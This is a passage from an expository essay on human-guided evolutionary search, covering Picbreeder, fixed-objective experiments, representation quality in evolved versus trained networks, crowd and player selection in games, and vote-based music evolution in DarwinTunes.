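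Later work by the same researchers identifies two weaknesses. First, according to the summary of *Data from: Upload any object and evolve it* (2013), users had collectively had to start from random shapes, so the project let people upload existing objects to evolve. Second, *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking* (Cheney, Clune and colleagues, 2013) still describes interactive evolution as slow and its users as tiring quickly, and proposes inferring people's preferences from their gaze.

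Others have extended the method to animation by giving the CPPN time as an extra input. Tweraser and colleagues had 40 people try static and animated versions of such programs. The participants enjoyed breeding animations more and thought the results were more complex. *Limbomorphs* (2026) describes Gifbreeder, a recent website where users breed short animated images in this way.

### What untrained people could steer

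Picbreeder's users did not need to understand CPPNs, and many had no particular goal, but their choices are probably why the published images include recognisable skulls, butterflies, cars and teapots. When Secretan and colleagues evolved a set of images by selecting parents at random, for similar numbers of generations, the results had more structure than random noise but resembled nothing familiar. This comparison was informal, because the researchers judged a small set of examples by eye and asked no outsiders to rate them.

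The tags give some idea of what people steered evolution towards. The ten most common were Face, Eye, Alien, Creature, Fish, Bird, Cool Pattern, Dog, Animal and Ghost. Nine of the ten name a being or part of one. CPPNs favour symmetry, which makes faces easier to find, but the program contains no definition of a face. Users noticed images that looked slightly like faces and bred from them, as Darwin's pigeon fanciers bred from birds with unusual tails.

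An experiment in Takagi's survey suggests that this kind of help benefits novices most. People lit a computer-generated figure with three lights to give an intended impression, such as gloomy or heroic, once by adjusting the lights by hand and once by breeding the settings. Breeding helped those with little or no experience of lighting design, but made no significant difference for experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and how to get it. Writing about Picbreeder, Secretan and colleagues also say that interactive evolution is no match for expert practitioners.

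Pictures are an easy test of human judgment because everything that matters about a Picbreeder image is visible at a glance. Someone breeding programs or molecules would have to choose among things whose most important properties aren't visible. Endless Forms comes slightly closer to this, since users can't tell from a rotating view of a chair whether it will hold a person's weight. But they were mostly making small ornaments, and a bad choice cost them a few dollars at most.

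Picbreeder also had no standard of success apart from whether an image pleased the person breeding it. Breeders of meat chickens learned of their mistake because lameness is bad whatever the birds weigh, but there is no comparable measure for a picture of a teapot. We therefore can't use the site to learn whether people's choices continue to match what is valuable when a search adapts to their taste.

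Finally, Picbreeder drew new images only when a user asked for them, so users could look at each screenful before the next one appeared. At 15 images per round, 155,000 rounds come to about 2.3 million images in three years. Evolution stopped when users lost interest, whereas an automated search can continue without them.

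## Does human choice find things that a fixed objective misses?

Picbreeder's users bred skulls, butterflies and teapots, mostly without setting out to. A program with a fixed target can run without rest, so it might have found the same pictures sooner. Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* by using six Picbreeder images as targets for the software that had produced them.

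### Six pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley kept Picbreeder's encoding and its NEAT algorithm but replaced the person with a score for likeness to the target. The program compared the brightness of every pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If c is one of these n features in a candidate image and t is the same feature in the target, then

err = (1/n) · Σ (1 − e^(−5|c − t|))

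fitness = 1 − err²

A perfect copy scores 1. A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75, which requires an err below 0.5. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The table gives the figures for each original Picbreeder image, followed by the program's averages over its successful runs.

| Target | Original: generations | Original: functions | Original: connections | Program: successful runs | Program: generations | Program: functions | Program: connections |
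|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 | 75 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 | 57 | 0 | – | – | – |

The skull's lineage took 74 generations of 15 images each, or about 1,100 images. Each automated run that failed to find the skull produced 150 images per generation for 30,000 generations, or 4.5 million images. Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to complexity, but the Warp has a smaller network than the Eye, and its user found it in five generations.

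When the program did succeed, its networks were much larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score, which rewards any small patch that improves the likeness, so the program adds a little structure for each patch. The original crescent needed only seven functions because they shaped the whole picture at once.

A bad scoring formula would be a simpler explanation for the failures, so the researchers tested theirs. They gave the program the correct wiring for the Simple image, so it had to find only the five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations.

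### From a crescent to a skull

The skull's ancestors include images that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users picked these images because they liked them, not because they resembled a skull. The lineage acquired left-right symmetry between generations 20 and 36, and later a face-like shape with eyes and a mouth. Once the network had a symmetrical layout, its descendants could inherit it and add detail to both sides together.

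A program that scores images by their likeness to a skull is unlikely to keep a symmetrical dish, and may give a higher score to a lopsided smudge that happens to be dark where the eye sockets should be. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of likeness would make this worse, because a donut looks nothing like a skull and would score even lower.

A user and an automated search both produced the Eye. The user's images looked nothing like an eye for roughly the first seven generations, and the Eye was finished five generations later. Only one automated run succeeded. Its images resembled the target along the way, and it took 4,840 generations.

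Stanley thinks such cases are typical of innovation, in technology and culture as well as in evolution. He and Joel Lehman developed this into a general argument against fixed objectives in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They favour keeping many different things that somebody found worthwhile in themselves, and letting other people discover where they lead. Stanley adds that it is in your interest for others not to follow the path you think is right, because they may lay the stepping stones for your own discoveries.

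This argument applies to ambitious goals whose intermediate steps nobody knows. A fixed objective worked for the Illinois maize breeders because an ear with slightly more oil was a step towards maize with much more. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of goal one has. The argument also provides no way to choose which artifacts to keep. Almost any artifact could turn out to be a stepping stone to something, and no search can build on all of them.

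### How fair was the test?

Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after Picbreeder's users had found them. The users could have succeeded with any of thousands of pictures, but the program had to match a particular one. Similarly, someone regularly wins the lottery, but a player named beforehand almost never does. People also do badly at the program's task. Woolley and Stanley call it "virtually impossible" for a person to breed the skull again from scratch.

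They reply that we should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat one of them. Picbreeder also produced a dolphin, a penguin, a candle and an octopus, which is hard to attribute to a single lucky result. Their standard seems better, but the experiment did not apply it to the program, which got credit only for matching its target.

The evidence about network size is weaker than it looks. Woolley and Stanley print the final networks from ten runs per target, and the size of these networks hardly depends on the target. They have 12 to 27 functions and 15 to 34 connections, whether the target was the Simple image, whose original network has 5 connections, or the Butterfly, whose original network has 75. The program may have drifted towards a typical size under its settings, which would make its networks too big for simple pictures and too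 small for complex ones. Networks also tend to grow with the number of generations, and the Simple image came from the first generation.

The program's search also differed from Picbreeder's. It used larger populations and, unlike Picbreeder, divided them into species. It worked from a single evolving population, while Picbreeder's users could return to any image that anyone had published. Some of the difference in results may come from this archive rather than from Picbreeder's lack of a goal.

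Finally, gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, easily reproduces Picbreeder images with only likeness to the target as its guide. It repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Earle and colleagues also note that evolution towards known Picbreeder images does better with quality-diversity search, which keeps the best artifact in each of many niches instead of one overall winner. So the 2011 result shows that one kind of evolution, guided only by likeness, usually fails to reach these pictures, not that fixed objectives cannot reach them. However, gradient descent could copy the skull only because somebody had already found it.

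### The same skull, built differently

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley used such copies to ask whether it matters how a network arrives at a picture. They took Picbreeder's networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rewrote each one in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network for 100,000 steps to match the original picture. The copy of the skull looked identical to the original.

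Each node in these networks has a value at every point of the image, so researchers can draw what each node contributes. In the evolved skull, symmetry appears in the early layers, and different nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, most nodes show irregular patches, and the picture becomes symmetrical only at the final output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained skull distorted it and broke its symmetry. The researchers selected the examples they printed, trying to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative. They released the full set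 so others could check.

They call the disorder in the trained copies a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity in disconnected pieces, such as drawing a butterfly's left and right wings separately. It is entangled because things that should vary independently change together, so altering the apple's size also alters its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a 2025 theory paper, describes the difference in causal terms, noting that two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still behave differently when someone intervenes.

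This matters for open-ended search because each new artifact is made by changing an existing one. Someone who branches from the evolved skull gets skulls with different expressions, while branching from the copy would give mostly damaged skulls, even though the two pictures are the same. A reviewer who saw only the pictures could not tell which was the better stepping stone.

The hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this disorder, possibly in large language models too. The evidence for language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had separate procedures for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but they point out that it may have unified the procedures or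 may just have learned enough separate ones to hide the problem. The claim is therefore difficult to test by asking a model questions.

### What later work found

For the small networks, the observation has held up fairly well. A network that looks disordered node by node might still have a tidy representation spread across combinations of nodes, so Kumar and colleagues also changed weights along random directions. This still produced meaningful variations of the evolved skull and meaningless distortions of the trained one. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLU, a standard activation function, instead of Picbreeder's mixture of sines and Gaussians. They examined only three images in detail, though they cite earlier work that found well-organised networks to be common on Picbreeder.

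It is less clear that the objective is the cause. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of Picbreeder's networks, randomised the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. This restored some of the order, including symmetrical features, but the result was fragile. Kumar and colleagues had made three similar attempts with the skull, and all of them got stuck. Do and colleagues then trained dense networks and repeatedly removed nodes that duplicated others in the same layer, reducing one network from 5,477 weights to 343. This also produced more orderly features, at least when the network had the right number of layers for the picture.

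Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, whether the picture still showed a skull. Three other ways of pruning to the same size scored zero on all three Picbreeder images, while their method always scored above zero. The measure is imperfect because a weight that does nothing would also pass. Still, all these networks had a fixed target, so some of the order seems to depend on wiring and depth, which a designer can change while keeping the objective.

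Two of the original researchers have since tested whether the order is useful. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) study how networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. They repeatedly trained each network on only part of its picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the part they had left out. Picbreeder's networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch.

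The variations, such as opening the skull's mouth, suited the evolved networks. Lehman and Stanley say that changes that are too large, or that don't fit a network's organisation, can break it and cause forgetting. They also reduced forgetting in fresh networks by training them to imitate well-organised ones, and saw less forgetting in networks they had built by hand for a simple mathematical function. Human selection is therefore not the only way to get a well-organised network.

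### People's taste or the missing goal?

Picbreeder differed from Woolley and Stanley's program both because people did the choosing and because the system as a whole had no goal. Some evidence suggests that the lack of a goal explains the different results. Users who arrived wanting a particular image often found the site frustrating, even though they could judge images as well as other users. Novelty search also solved its deceptive maze without a goal and without anyone picking parents.

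But removing the goal isn't enough, since random choice has no goal either. Earle and colleagues recently reran Picbreeder with every choice made at random and compared the results with the human archive. The human archive covered a set of 1,824 common objects better, scoring 0.089 against 0.080 for random choice, and was more visually varied, at 0.681 against 0.612. A vision-language model choosing without a set objective scored 0.087 for object coverage but only 0.614 for visual variety, barely better than random choice. Some form of taste does seem to help, and a person need not supply it at the moment of choosing, although such a model has learned from what people made.

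The encoding also helps because it favours symmetry, which people like, so users could find a useful organising principle early by picking what looked good. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an attraction to regularity may be part of why people choose good stepping stones. In a search for molecules or computer programs, attractiveness may be a much weaker guide to which results make good stepping stones.

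A better-controlled experiment would randomly assign people to breed towards a target or to follow their interest, then ask outsiders to judge the results without knowing which group had bred them. Woolley and Stanley's evidence of how users with a target fared came only from practical experience.

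## How can limited human attention guide a very large search?

Unlike Picbreeder, an automated search doesn't wait for anyone to look at its results. Suppose a search produces a million candidates a day, people look at a fraction f of them, and each judgment takes s seconds. If a judge works eight hours a day, or 28,800 seconds, keeping up requires

people = 1,000,000 × f × s / 28,800

| Time per judgment | To see every candidate | To see one in a thousand |
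|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35 people | 1 person for 17 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 347 people | 1 person for under 3 hours |
| 10 minutes | 20,833 people | 21 people |
| 8 hours | 1,000,000 people | 1,000 people |

Showing candidates in groups helps when people can judge them at a glance. *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) describes a maze experiment in which people took about ten seconds to choose from a screen of 12 robots, including the computer's processing time. At that rate, fewer than 30 people could look at a million robots in a day. But people can't compare 12 mathematical proofs in ten seconds.

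Showing people only one candidate in a thousand saves far more attention, but the results then depend heavily on how the system chooses which ones they see. If 100 of the million candidates are worth building on, a random sample of a thousand has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A rule that favours unusual candidates or a model trained on human judgments might do better. But either would discard 999 candidates for each one that reaches a person, so it would make most of the decisions.

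A person can guide a very large search with a few choices, because each choice of parent determines where the next candidates come from. Someone who picks one parent from a screen of 12, ten times in a row, sees 120 candidates but chooses among 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible sequences of picks. Inspecting the results takes more looking, because a reviewer who has to catch one dangerous artifact must either look at it or rely on a filter to flag it.

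### Letting the machine explore between choices

Takagi's limit of 10 or 20 generations per user restricts how many times a person chooses, not how much the computer does between choices. Woolley and Stanley's method, novelty-assisted interactive evolution, therefore uses novelty search for most of the exploring while people make the choices.

They tested it on two of Lehman and Stanley's mazes, one of medium difficulty and one hard. The user sees the paths that 12 robots took through the maze, selects the promising ones and presses one of three buttons. "Step" breeds the next 12 robots from the selected ones, as in ordinary interactive evolution. "Novelty" makes 250 variants of the selected robots and runs novelty search from them in the background. The search normally stops when it finds 12 robots that finish somewhere different enough from all the robots the session has produced, and it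 shows them to the user with the most novel first. "Optimize" evolves the selected robots by favoring closeness to the exit, which works well once a robot is past the dead ends.

Six people who already knew about novelty search each solved both mazes five times. For comparison, five people each solved both mazes six times without the "Novelty" button. The researchers also ran searches with no human choices. The table shows averages over 30 runs. A trial is a test of one robot in the maze.

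| | Medium: trials | Medium: human choices | Hard: trials | Hard: human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with "Novelty" | 6,729 | 30.1 | 7,481 | 32.0 |
| People without "Novelty" | 12,741 | 148.8 | 24,447 | 1,179.5 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | – | 33,320 | – |
| Search rewarded for following the right path | 22,594 | – | 26,954 | – |

With the button, users solved the hard maze in under seven minutes on average. They saw roughly 400 of the 7,481 robots, or about one in twenty, and the computer ran about 230 trials for each choice they made, compared with about 20 without the button. The size of the reduction in choices on the hard maze is uncertain, because the number of choices without the button varied widely (a standard deviation of 1,838) and a few very long runs probably raised the average. The fivefold reduction on the medium maze is more reliable.

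The last row of the table shows a test of whether people succeeded because they could see the way through the maze. Woolley and Stanley placed invisible waypoints along the correct path and rewarded robots for reaching them, but this search still needed 3.6 times as many trials on the hard maze as people with the "Novelty" button. They suggest that people also notice subtler signs, such as a robot looping back on itself before rejoining the right path, which may make it a poor parent even though it got far. A plot of where the robots finished gives this some support. In the human-led runs, few robots ended in the big dead ends and many finished near important corners, where users were apparently trying to breed one that could make the turn.

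These users had an exit to reach, and everyone could agree on whether a robot had reached it. The experiment shows that people and novelty search can solve a deceptive problem together, but it did not test whether people can guide a search that has no goal. The method also depends on the distance function. Comparing where robots finish works for a maze. But if a chemist used a distance function that compared only molecular weights, the "Novelty" button would offer 12 molecules of different weights, and the chemist might never see a difference that mattered.

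### Paying people to choose

Another way to deal with fatigue is to replace tired judges with fresh ones. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* (2013), Lehman and Miikkulainen paid people to judge images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For five cents, a worker rated nine images from one to five for aesthetic appeal. Five workers rated each generation, and an image had offspring in proportion to how many of the five gave it their highest rating. The researchers had tried averaging the ratings, but this favoured mediocre images, because many of the interesting ones got high ratings from some workers and low ratings from others.

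A run lasted ten generations and so cost $2.50. Across the whole project, 726 workers completed 2,300 tasks, which comes to $115 before fees. At the same price, rating a million images once each would cost about $5,600, and rating them five times each about $28,000. Expert judgment is much more expensive. If a specialist paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes on each candidate, judging a million would cost $10 million, though judging one in a thousand of them would cost $10,000.

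Lehman and Miikkulainen paid for every judgment, so they tried not to spend money on dull images. In some runs, a program first evolved images with rare combinations of features such as symmetry, brightness and compressibility, and the workers started from those instead of random images. Other workers then rated the results. The final images from these runs scored significantly higher than both their starting images and the final images from runs with random starts. As with the "Novelty" button, human choices achieved more when the machine had first produced options worth choosing between.

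Paid selection also worked on a task that few people would do for fun, arranging four fixed pictures on a page. The pictures began bunched in the top left corner and spread out over ten generations, and raters significantly preferred the final layouts to the first ones. The raters had not made the selections but came from the same website as the people who had, so the result shows that the layouts came to suit that group and may not show that they were good by any other standard.

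In the two image-evolution experiments, 419 of the 620 workers did a single task, so they never saw an image that their choice had helped to produce. Only 65 did more than four. Unlike Picbreeder's users, who could spend an evening evolving an image towards a butterfly, these workers could not pursue a goal of their own. Their taste influenced the images, but the researchers decided what to ask them and how to use the answers. Payment can also affect judgments by rewarding speed. A worker who spent ten seconds on each image would have earned $2 an hour, and one who spent two seconds would have earned $10. *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview*, a set of lecture slides, suggests that inconsistent ratings can still guide evolution and may even encourage exploration. That is plausible for random errors, but hurried workers may all favour whatever stands out at a glance, and those errors would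 not cancel out.

### How weapons breed in Galactic Arms Race

A system can also use choices that people already make, which requires no extra attention from them. Hastings, Guha and Stanley (2009), in *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game*, built an online game on this principle. Players fly spaceships and shoot at aliens, pirates and sometimes one another. Their weapons spray coloured particles, and a CPPN, the type of network that draws Picbreeder's images, sets each particle's speed, direction and colour from its position. All evolved weapons fire bursts of the same strength and number of particles, so evolution changes only the pattern.

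A ship carries three weapons. While a player fires one, its fitness rises at a constant rate and the fitness of the other two falls at the same rate, within limits of 1 and 1,000. When the player destroys an enemy base or a large monster, a new weapon appears. In 80% of cases it is a mutated copy of a weapon a player already holds, and each weapon's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness. If players held just three weapons, with fitness scores of 600, 300 and 100, the weapons' chances of being copied would be 60%, 30% and 10%. Another 10% of new weapons come from a pool the designers bred beforehand, and the last 10% are random.

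The new weapon can't reproduce until a player picks it up. A small preview shows how it fires, and the player must drop one of the ship's three weapons to take it. Players therefore select twice, first when they decide what to carry and again when they decide what to fire. The simple starting weapons never reproduce. If the game draws one as a parent, it supplies a weapon from the designers' pool instead.

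The game's official server registered 1,007 players in about two months. They came across 379,081 weapons and picked up 132,722 of them, or 35%. The number of pickups is close to the 155,000 rounds of selection that Picbreeder recorded in three years, although picking up a gun is a smaller decision than choosing the parents of a new generation. The average weapon came from a lineage of 16 generations, and the longest lineage had 98.

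Hastings and colleagues describe nine popular styles of weapon, including guns that build a wall of particles in front of the ship, surround it with a shield, or drop slow clouds as mines. Some styles were new to the designers. The researchers grouped the weapons by eye and did not measure diversity, so we know that players bred several useful kinds but not whether variety grew over time.

Players made 98.5% of their kills with evolved weapons, which Hastings and colleagues take as a sign that players preferred these to the starting weapons. But the starting weapons shoot only in straight lines, so almost any varied set of guns might have displaced them. To find out how much the players' choices contributed, researchers would have to give some players randomly generated weapons instead, an experiment Hastings and colleagues suggest as future work.

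### How flowers spread in Petalz

*Petalz* (Risi, Lehman and colleagues, 2015) describes a gentler game, which ran on Facebook. Each player decorates a balcony with flowers, whose shapes and colours also come from CPPNs. Pollinating a flower produces mutated seedlings, and cross-pollinating two flowers mixes their networks. The player then sees up to five miniature seedlings and chooses which to plant, as in ordinary interactive evolution.

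The market and the social features add selection by other players. A player who likes a flower can offer its seeds for 10 to 9,999 in-game coins, and must pay a listing fee of 10% of the price, which discourages people from flooding the market with poor flowers. The buyer gets a decoration and can also breed a new lineage from it, much as a Picbreeder user could branch from someone else's image. Players can also post flowers to their friends' Facebook pages and "like" the ones they see, which contributes to selection indirectly by helping a flower reach people who might breed from it.

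Detailed figures exist only for a four-month test with 22 players, including the five researchers. The players bred 3,703 flowers, listed seeds for sale 826 times and made 241 sales. At the end, 73% of the flowers on display descended from flowers that other players had bred. The average displayed flower had a lineage of about 103 generations and seven contributors. The game later grew to more than 1,900 registered users and 38,646 distinct flowers.

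The game's 80 flower "species" are limited evidence of diversity, because Risi and colleagues chose that number and could have chosen 40 or 200. They trained a program on 2,000 flowers that players had bred, and it sorted them into 80 groups by their appearance in small black-and-white images. The designers also fixed a number in the encoding that gave most flowers a multiple of six petals. The species did give players a reason to look for variety, because the game displayed a chart of the ones they had yet to discover. A player might breed a flower to fill a gap in the chart, even if they did not find it attractive.

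### What does use measure?

A player may fire a gun because it is interesting, but also because it kills quickly, they are used to it, they have found nothing better, or they just picked it up and want to try it. The fitness score counts the firing the same way whatever the reason. Hastings and colleagues see this as an advantage, since designers don't have to decide whether players care more about beauty or effectiveness. But it is a serious problem if the aim is to learn what people find interesting.

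Power probably matters most in a fighting game. Players who fought one another favoured guns whose particles stop at a fixed distance and hang there as a hazard, which suggests they wanted to win. Pantaleev's *In Search of Patterns* describes a small text-based role-playing game that also evolves characters' abilities according to how much players use them. That game seems likely to have the same bias towards whatever wins fights.

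Judging things by how often people use them also undervalues things they rarely need. Suppose a player keeps a shield gun for emergencies and fires an ordinary gun the rest of the time. The player evidently values the shield gun, since it takes up one of the ship's three weapon slots, but its fitness falls whenever the player fires anything else and may drop to the minimum of 1. Stepping stones are undervalued too, because a dull gun that could lead to something remarkable will get few shots and therefore few offspring. Once a player drops a gun, it leaves the breeding population, whereas a Picbreeder image that nobody liked stayed on the site for others to find.

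Hastings and colleagues anticipated two of these biases. They introduced the falling fitness to keep guns that need many shots, such as wall guns, from dominating, and the limit of 1,000 to keep frequent players from having too much influence. The limit only reduces that influence. If a frequent player's favourite gun has reached 1,000 and an occasional player's favourite is at 50, the frequent player's gun is still 20 times as likely to be a parent.

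In Petalz, sales also depend on price and visibility. Sellers asked for 217 coins on average, but the flowers that sold went for an average of 164. They also had more likes, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.36 for all listed flowers. Risi and colleagues conclude that players paid for flowers they found attractive. But the market let buyers sort flowers by likes, so well-liked flowers may have sold partly because more people saw them.

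Availability can distort selection even when people judge each item honestly. In a hypothetical game with two kinds of weapon, players use A 30% of the time it is offered and B 40% of the time, so they prefer B. The game makes 300 offers in each round and happens to start by offering A twice as often as B. It then divides the next round's offers in proportion to the number of times players used each weapon.

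| Round | Offers of A | Offers of B | Uses of A | Uses of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 180 | 120 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 159 | 141 | 48 | 56 |

For two rounds, A gets more use and therefore more offspring, even though players like it less. B overtakes it in the third. If players had liked the two equally, A would have kept its two-to-one lead indefinitely, simply because it started with that lead.

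The outcome is worse if the game promotes the most-used kind. Suppose the kind players used more in the last round gets 80% of the offers. A then gets 240 offers and 72 uses, while B gets 60 offers and 24 uses. A stays ahead in every later round, and anyone who looks only at total use will conclude that players prefer A by three to one.

Dividing uses by offers corrects this error, since 72/240 is 30% and 24/60 is 40%. To do this, a system has to record what people saw as well as what they used. It also has to sometimes offer unpopular items, because it cannot estimate how much people like something they never see. Galactic Arms Race partly does this by drawing a fifth of its new weapons from the designers' pool or at random. The correction does not help with power or habit, because those affect what people do with an item after they have seen it. All these biases can arise even if no search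 has learned to exploit people's attention.

### Can people give direction without knowing it?

Hastings and colleagues write that "users do not need to know that they are interacting with an evolutionary algorithm". The mechanism does work without that knowledge, just as Darwin's dog owners changed their breeds without intending to. But the researchers were open about what the game was doing. Stanley announced in *Experimental Video Game Evolves Its Own Content*, a July 2009 post on the technology news site Slashdot, that the weapons evolve from what users liked in the past, and the post brought in many players. One of the game's screens also showed each weapon's fitness and the number of shots fired. Many players could therefore have known how the system worked, though nobody reports how many did.

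Little was at stake for them, since the worst outcome was a disappointing gun. Consent matters more if a company uses the same method to decide which drugs, news stories or software agents to develop further. People might reasonably object to having their habits counted as approval. Someone who reads every story about a murder may not want more of them, and they can't correct that inference if they don't know the system has made it.

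Players who don't know that they are selecting influence the search, but it is misleading to say that they direct it. Someone who fires a wall gun during an attack is trying to survive the next few seconds, not deciding which weapons should exist next month. The designers made that decision for them by treating firing as a vote. A player who knows the rule can fire a strange gun to see its descendants, or stop using a strong one that they are tired of seeing. Knowing the rule also lets players manipulate the score, so informed use is not automatically a better measure of interest.

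Players can also steer the search more directly. *Interactive Genetic Engineering Of Evolved Video Game Content* describes a later addition to Galactic Arms Race that let players alter evolved weapons by hand. Those who don't want to do this can just play.

Hastings and colleagues didn't ask players for their opinions because constant questions would spoil the game, but the game could have asked occasionally. If it had asked players to rate one in every hundred weapons it offered, it would have collected about 3,800 ratings, or fewer than four per player in two months. The researchers could then have compared the ratings with the number of shots fired to see how closely use matched liking, and players would have known from being asked that their opinion counted.

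## How can many people's judgments be combined without favouring only what is popular?

Suppose 100 people, half of them metal fans and half baroque fans, rate three short pieces of music from 1 to 10. A program then breeds new music from the winner.

| | Metal fans | Baroque fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted guitar | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Harpsichord | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Soft piano | 6 | 6 | 6 |

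The program picks the piano, which is nobody's favourite. If there were 60 metal fans and 40 baroque fans, the guitar would average 5.8 and the piano would still win. The next generation would all be variations on the piano, so neither group would see what might have evolved from its favourite.

Counting each person's favourite changes the winner to the guitar, which gets 60 votes from the metal fans. The harpsichord gets 40 from the baroque fans, and the piano gets none. Lehman and Miikkulainen counted their paid workers' highest ratings for much the same reason. But the baroque fans get nothing when the guitar wins.

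The piano is a sensible choice for a shop that can play only one piece. An open-ended search can keep several parents, so it doesn't have to compromise, but it needs a rule for dividing people's limited attention among different tastes.

### Art that evolves by vote

Early group systems mostly pooled people's choices. In Sims's exhibit *Genetic Images*, several visitors could select pictures at the same time or continue where earlier visitors had stopped. His 1997 exhibit *Galapagos* let visitors evolve virtual three-dimensional creatures in a similar way.

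*The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (Draves, 2005) describes Electric Sheep, a screen saver that moved voting onto home computers. It shows abstract animations called sheep, and users vote on them with the up and down arrow keys. Sheep with more votes have more offspring, which Draves described to Vice as a "popularity contest". Users can also design sheep by hand. Draves concluded that the system did more to amplify its human contributors' creativity than to optimise for votes.

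The Living Image Project ran online from September 2006 to November 2007. Visitors could cast up to 25 votes a day for their favourite images, and a new generation appeared after 300 votes. Secretan and colleagues report that 8,346 votes produced only 25 generations, whereas a single Picbreeder session averaged 20 generations. Voters also had no way to coordinate. If some saw the beginnings of a face in an image and others saw a fish, they could unknowingly pull its descendants in different directions.

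Secretan and colleagues designed Picbreeder to avoid the mediocre compromises they saw in pooled choices, but they did not ask anyone to rate the pooled images. Averaging people's ratings can produce attractive images, at least in a small group. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) had five people rate 15 images per generation for 25 generations and used the average ratings to choose the parents of the next generation. Ratings rose, and people found the evolved images more attractive than random ones.

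Hall and Yaman's program also replaced any image that was too similar to another. That rule keeps the images varied, but it doesn't protect images that only a minority love. An image that one person rates 10 and the other four rate 2 averages 3.6, however unusual it is.

### Music bred by 6,931 listeners

The largest of these experiments in shared selection used music. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, built a website called DarwinTunes that bred loops of sound. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), the program kept 100 eight-second loops, which began as random noises. Listeners rated them in batches of 20, from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". In each generation, the program paired the ten highest-rated loops in a batch and replaced the whole batch with their 20 offspring.

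The experiment ran for 2,513 generations. Inside Science gives totals of 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops, an average of about 1.7 ratings per loop. No large audience voted on any single loop. Listeners' tastes combined over time, because a lineage had to please one small group of listeners after another.

This procedure works much like majority rule. Four offspring come from each pair of parents. A bassline that only one parent has passes to two of the four on average, if each offspring takes its parts from either parent at random. Suppose a share p of listeners would put loops with that bassline in the better half of a batch, and one listener rates each loop. A share p of the copies then become parents, and each of these parents passes the bassline to two offspring. One copy therefore turns into 2p copies on average, and the bassline spreads only if

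2p > 1, or p > 1/2.

If 30% of listeners love the bassline and the rest reject it, ten copies become six on average, then fewer, until it dies out. This happens no matter how strongly the 30% feel about it.

In a separate test, volunteers who did not know how old the loops were consistently preferred the more evolved ones, which suggests that the music did improve. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity levelled off at about the same time. Both were still short of the values that the researchers estimated would please listeners most, so appeal did not level off simply because listeners had everything they wanted.

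To find the cause, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which divides evolutionary change into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait of a loop, such as its appeal, w is its number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive when more appealing loops have more offspring. The second is transmission, where Δz is the difference in z between a loop's offspring and the loop. If the chosen parents are 0.4 points more appealing than average but their offspring are 0.4 points less appealing than the parents, the population's average appeal stays the same.

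Listeners still chose better loops, but the offspring increasingly lost what made their parents good. MacCallum explained to New Atlas that mixing two complex loops broke up good combinations, so one offspring might inherit two basslines while another inherited two tunes. Illinois maize breeders had a related problem when oil content became less heritable. The levelling off therefore isn't evidence that listeners ran out of new things to like, and the researchers hoped that different rates of mutation and mixing would improve the music further.

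In a published reply, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) call for more work on how much cultural change comes from selection and how much from people transforming what they pass on. The listeners were also not a random sample of the public. The loops came to sound like electronic dance music, and Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, suspected that ravers had done much of the rating. He found the loops danceable but said nobody would want to listen to them all night.

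### What changes when people see what is popular

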